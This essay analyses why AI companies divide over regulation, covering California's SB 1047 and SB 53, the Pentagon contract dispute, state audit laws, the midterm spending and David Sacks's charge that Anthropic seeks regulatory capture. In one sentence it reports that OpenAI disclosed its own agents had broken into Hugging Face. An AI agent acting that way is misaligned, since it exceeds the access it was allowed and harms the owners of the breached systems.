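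The theory can't show what a company's leaders believe. Suppose a state considers making every dairy pay $200,000 a year for safety tests. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a dairy with $100 million in sales and 10 percent for one with $2 million. The owner of the large dairy testifies for the bill. She may want to drive out small competitors, or she may have seen a child fall ill from contaminated milk, but her testimony would be the same either way. Anthropic's presence at the launch of the pope's encyclical is ambiguous in the same way.

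Changing the bill so that the state paid for the small dairies' tests would reveal more about an owner's motives. An owner who cared only about safety would have little reason to withdraw her support, while one who wanted fewer competitors would lose interest. Even this method is imperfect, because an owner who cared about safety might object to the extra taxes. Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

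### What kept the divisions going

Each division lasted as long as companies could still influence an important decision. Philip Morris and its rivals disagreed for years about whether Congress should give the FDA power over tobacco, but after Congress did, they shared an interest in limiting how the agency used that power. The climate coalition lost members as the treaty it opposed became less likely to take effect. GM and Toyota stopped fighting California when the federal government was about to change sides. If the AI industry follows the same pattern, it should stay divided at least until Congress settles how much states may regulate AI.

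Written commitments also helped. Ford's agreement with California covered cars through the 2026 model year, so the company could not simply drop it when the politics changed. BP's support for mandatory climate limits, by contrast, depended on its membership in a group it could leave at any time.

Three examples are too few to show how often industries divide or how long their divisions usually last. This section covers only industries whose companies disagreed in public, so it leaves out every industry that stayed united. The examples are also not fully independent, since Ford and GM appear in both the car and climate cases. AI differs from all three in that its companies are arguing about catastrophes that have not happened, whereas by 2009 nobody seriously doubted that cigarettes killed people.

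The outcome of the car makers' split also depended heavily on one election. If Trump had won in 2020, GM and Toyota might have stayed in court for years, and the split would now look like evidence that such divisions last.

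## What decides which side a company takes

Anthropic usually took the stricter side in the eight disputes over AI, but its allies changed from dispute to dispute. The last column of the table gives the degree of separation: 1 for opposed statements, 2 for opposed positions on a named rule, 3 for rival organisations, and 4 for frontier labs that stay allied across several disputes even when doing so hurts them.

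| Issue | One side | The other side | Binding? | Cost of the position | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 and SB 53 | Anthropic, cautiously on SB 1047 and firmly on SB 53; Musk on SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft on SB 1047; Andreessen Horowitz on both | Yes, though Newsom vetoed SB 1047 | Little, because SB 1047 never took effect | 2 |
| The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause | Anthropic refused | OpenAI and xAI reportedly accepted | Yes | Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and, it says, billions in other business | 2 |
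| Pope Leo's encyclical | Anthropic spoke at the launch | A few founders and investors, but no large company | No | Almost nothing | 1 |
| Open weights and chip exports | Anthropic | Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, then OpenAI and Google, on open weights; the trade group ITI on chips | The chip bills would be | Anthropic left a trade group that had defended it | 2 |
| State audits | Anthropic in Massachusetts; Anthropic and OpenAI in Illinois | OpenAI and Google in Massachusetts | Yes in Illinois; not yet in Massachusetts | Nothing yet | 2 |
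| Slower development and the White House accord | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk | Nvidia; Meta had doubts | No | Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training | 1 |
| The midterms | Anthropic and some of its staff | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman; Meta ran its own committees | No rule at stake | $40 million for Anthropic and $25 million for the Brockmans | 3 |
| A federal AI law | Anthropic, which wants a strong standard before Congress overrides states | OpenAI and trade groups, which put more weight on overriding them | It would be | Anthropic's draft bill annoyed its allies | 1 |

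Some of these grades are debatable. Anthropic left ITI but did not join or fund a rival association, so the chip dispute stays at 2. The midterms get a 3 mainly because of individuals such as Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than OpenAI's. The federal fight gets a 1 because no two large companies have publicly taken opposite sides on the same bill. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025, but the companies that wanted the ban argued for it largely through trade groups.

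### Who moved and who stayed together

OpenAI changed position most often. In 2024 it told California to leave regulation of catastrophic risks to the federal government. In 2026 it supported Illinois's audit law, opposed a stricter one in Massachusetts a few weeks later, and agreed in September that development should slow. Musk supported California's SB 1047, but his company xAI later sued over Colorado's AI law. Microsoft opposed SB 1047, supported Anthropic in court, and then led the open-weights letter that Anthropic did not sign.

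Google and OpenAI take the same side more consistently than any other pair of frontier labs. Both opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and the Massachusetts proposal two years later. They also signed the open-weights letter on the same weekend, and both stayed in ITI. They fall short of the fourth degree because neither has lost anything by taking these shared positions. Anthropic has no partner this consistent. OpenAI sided with it on the Illinois law and on slowing down, but disagreed with it in most of the other disputes.

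### What five companies propose

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), published on the website Tech Policy Press, examines the main policy statements of five developers. The table summarizes its findings.

| Company | Power to stop a release | Outside checks | States and Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Congress should override states only with a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework |
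| OpenAI | A larger role for the existing federal testing centre; no position on blocking | Independent audits in every state law | Similar state laws lead to a national standard |
| Google | None; developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding states |
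| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | Criticises the current patchwork |
| Meta | None; rejects review before release | Not mentioned | Unclear |

Pielemeier and colleagues think the most consequential disagreement is over slowing or stopping development. Their comparison also suggests why Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal, a decision it has barely explained in public. Google wants a yearly check on whether a company followed its own process, an approach close to the Illinois law. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the models themselves would be judged by evaluators three or four times a year.

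However, policy papers are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Microsoft proposed the strictest idea in the table, a licensing plan, but a year later it opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. Anthropic's June framework suggested random assignment, but the company's draft federal bill left it out.

### Four explanations

A company might simply take the side its leaders believe in. That fits the September argument over pacing fairly well. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis said they were worried and supported a slower pace, while David Sacks called the fears a panic and Jensen Huang opposed new rules. Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Jensen Huang said the labs were emphasising security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?"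 he asked. That motive could explain a speech, but it is a poor explanation for delaying a model the company could otherwise sell.

OpenAI asked Massachusetts legislators to replace the proposal with a milder one four weeks after disclosing that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, so belief about risk does not explain its position there. Leaders also weigh AI's dangers against other dangers, which means two executives can agree about how powerful AI will become and still ask for opposite laws. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, expects superintelligence but argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

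A company's products best explain its position on the open-weights letter and the chip bills, since Nvidia profits from both open models and foreign customers. Products do not explain the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar models and the department wanted similar terms from both, but only Anthropic refused.

Business ties are an even worse guide. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia when it went public, WKNO reported in *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). These companies profit when Anthropic grows, but Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal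 that Anthropic wanted, and Nvidia fought the export rules.

Government pressure helps explain the White House accord. Huang opposed new rules in September and signed Trump's safety accord the same month, although its terms would place little burden on Nvidia. But the same pressure did not change Anthropic's position. On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). In July the company gave another $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter rules than the administration wants.

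Anthropic expects such choices to keep causing it trouble. In October it warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The possible results included investigations and worse treatment in government procurement and visa decisions. The company still planned to keep supporting political groups (TuttoTech, *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq*, 2026).

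Staff pressure had its clearest effect in the midterms, when objections from OpenAI employees reportedly led Brockman to cancel a second $25 million donation. It had no visible effect in 2024, when employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047 and their employers kept opposing it. Brockman could cancel a private donation himself without OpenAI changing its policy.

The public's anger was mostly about data centres. By August candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, and nearly 8 percent of video advertisements mentioned the centres, up from 1 percent a year earlier, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. Every large AI company needs data centres, so this anger gives none of them much reason to prefer one camp. It could also discourage warnings about AI.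 The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had fed the backlash, while Amodei blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, government and the technology industry.

None of the four explanations accounts for how often Anthropic and OpenAI disagree. The two companies sell the same kind of product and face the same voters, and their chief executives describe similar dangers. The most likely remaining difference is who runs each company and how much they will give up. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it was on a safe path. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust run by people with no financial stake can choose most of the board, so ordinary shareholders cannot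 easily outvote them. Founder control can favour either camp, though, since Zuckerberg also controls Meta.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules because they help its business. As early as May 2025, he said on the All-In podcast that the company sensationalised legitimate concerns and that "there is an agenda here", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026).

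In October 2025, shortly after California enacted SB 53, Trump's AI advisor David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported both men's remarks.

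Amodei and Sacks argued again in August 2026. Amodei wrote on 15 August that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere see it as a limit on corporate power. Sacks replied two days later that this was a straw man, because critics like him did not oppose all regulation. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued that a well-organised industry can win control of the rules because the public is dispersed and unorganised. As evidence, he said Anthropic had hired several AI officials from the Biden administration and built a large government-affairs department.

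Sacks's case comes down to a short argument:

1. Strict rules burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than they burden Anthropic.
2. Anthropic seeks strict rules.
3. Therefore Anthropic seeks them to gain an advantage.

### Exemptions and smaller rivals

The first premise is true of many regulations, because the cost of lawyers and paperwork does not rise in proportion to a company's revenue. Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports exempt small developers. SB 53, for example, imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

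Suppose complying with such a law costs $5 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, so it would pay about 0.014 percent of its revenue. A developer with $400 million in revenue would be exempt, while one with $600 million would pay about 0.8 percent, nearly 60 times Anthropic's share. Exemptions protect start-ups but not the medium-sized companies most likely to catch up with the leaders. Sacks's premise is therefore mostly wrong about start-ups, though partly right about medium-sized companies.

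MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks* reports that Amodei also defended Anthropic in October 2025 by writing that it works with tens of thousands of start-ups, so damaging them would make no sense. That is a good answer for a start-up that builds a legal-research tool on Claude, because it is a customer, but a weak one for a company that trains a competing model.

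Cohere, a Canadian start-up, trains its own models. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objected to Amodei's September essay, asking whether "a handful of select, market-dominant AI companies" should define safety standards for the whole world and describing their request to coordinate as "a cartel by any other name". His objection wasn't about compliance costs, so exempting Cohere from a law wouldn't address it. A bank choosing a model might still ask whether Cohere met standards that its largest competitors had helped to write. Gomez also has an interest in the matter, since anything that limits those competitors helps Cohere.

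### How strict Anthropic's requests are

The second premise is only partly true. Anthropic wants stricter rules than most of its competitors but looser ones than many safety campaigners do. It has supported the Massachusetts proposal and a federal power to block dangerous models. But in July 2024 it tried to narrow SB 1047, and its draft federal bill would have made an emergency shutdown harder than the FRONTIER Act would.

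*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts the company's opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement of the "far weaker" SB 53. The word "opposition" fits Anthropic's July letter on SB 1047 but not its more favourable August letter. The contrast is still a problem for Anthropic, but it is also a problem for Sacks's argument, because a company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals might have been expected to push hardest for the stricter bill.

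### Costs and the share offering

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on assuming that a company that gains from a rule supports it because of the gain. The best way to test this assumption is to look for positions that cost Anthropic more than they could bring in. In the strongest example, the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic gave up a contract and was blacklisted, and OpenAI got the business. Anthropic also delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks. These decisions make it hard to argue that all of its talk about safety is a commercial strategy. They are weaker evidence of why it supports any particular rule, because a company can refuse to build autonomous weapons on principle and support export controls for profit.

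Anthropic's stock-market listing gave critics another reason for suspicion, because Amodei called for slower development while the company was preparing to sell shares. The company submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, published the full document on 26 October, and priced the shares on 18 November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion privately (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

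The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, in the offering. They and their new shareholders have a lot to gain from rules that hold back cheaper competitors. Khaleej Times cites a study by the consultancy Capgemini in which 59 percent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

On the other hand, warning of catastrophe may put investors off. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that an accident at any frontier lab could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose from regulation, because companies list every risk they can think of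 to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

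The two positions are compatible if Anthropic would delay a model it thought unsafe but would not fall behind its rivals just to give society more time. Sacks had challenged Amodei and Altman to slow down without waiting for anyone. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced. An honest company that expected its competitors to carry on might be as reluctant as Anthropic to go first, though that reluctance may look like bad faith to Sacks.

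Sacks has financial interests too. In 2025 his investment firm, Craft Ventures, backed Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors, and the announcement mentioned his White House role, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. He says he and the firm have sold most of their AI holdings. His investments and Anthropic's share price don't show that either he or Amodei is wrong.

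### When a rule profits its sponsor

A rule can make money for the company that asked for it and still be good for the public. Suppose a law requires the two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, to test whether their models could help someone make a virus. Alder already runs most of the tests, so it spends $20 million more. Birch runs none, so it spends $60 million. While Birch catches up, $30 million of its profits move to Alder. Alder ends up $10 million better off, and Birch $90 million worse off.

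The $30 million is only a transfer, so the law costs society $80 million in testing. Society is $420 million better off if the tests prevent $500 million of expected harm, but $30 million worse off if they prevent only $50 million. Alder makes the same $10 million in both cases, so its profit doesn't show whether the law is worth having. FDA regulation of tobacco raised the same question, because it could protect both smokers and the maker of Marlboro.

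Researchers who study regulatory capture look mainly at results. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about which outcomes in AI policy might count as capture. They say capture happens when an industry takes over regulation, which then puts private welfare above public welfare. A company could therefore capture a regulator by accident while acting sincerely, or support a good law for selfish reasons. Companies that lobbied for rules too weak to protect anyone could also be guilty of capture, which is a problem for the accelerationists.

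By that standard, the best evidence against Anthropic is that its draft federal bill would let developers choose their own evaluators. This would suit every large lab and would probably make the evaluations more lenient. Sacks's main complaint was that the draft covered too many companies.

### What churches and public-interest groups changed

Anthropic's allies have helped it most in the states and in elections. Safety groups joined it in supporting the Massachusetts proposal, and Public First helped two people who wrote state AI laws win seats in Congress, although Anthropic had barred the use of its own gifts in elections. Religious allies gave it a platform at the Vatican and filed briefs supporting it in its case against the Pentagon. Both courts decided the case on other grounds, so the theologians' arguments about autonomous weapons probably made little difference. As far as the public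 record shows, no other frontier lab adopted Anthropic's position in any of these disputes because a church or campaign group asked it to.

The alliances cost Anthropic $40 million, which is very little for a company of its size. The damage to its reputation, and to its allies' reputations, may matter more. Sacks says the evaluator METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and so cannot be independent. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist who often criticises the leading AI companies, made a similar point. "If we're going to regulate, it can't be anyone they know," he said, as Huang and Isaac reported.

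In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion piece for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Wilcox (2026) makes a similar complaint about journalism. He notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early backer of Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places AI reporters in newsrooms. Sharing a donor with Anthropic makes those reporters' work easier to dismiss, although it does not show that the company controls what they write. The work of any campaign group that takes Anthropic's money is also easier to dismiss.

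Anthropic's disagreements with Pope Leo over machine consciousness and autonomous weapons have had few consequences so far, because the AI safety bills dealt with neither question. Its break with safety campaigners over the draft federal bill mattered more, because it concerned who could halt a dangerous model.

Within days Anthropic promised several changes to the draft. That is the clearest effect any of these alliances has had on a company's position. Politicians who want strict rules may soon ask Anthropic for more. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, campaigned for a cabinet-level agency that could shut models down. In October he said he wanted a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum", but Amodei opposes a pause.
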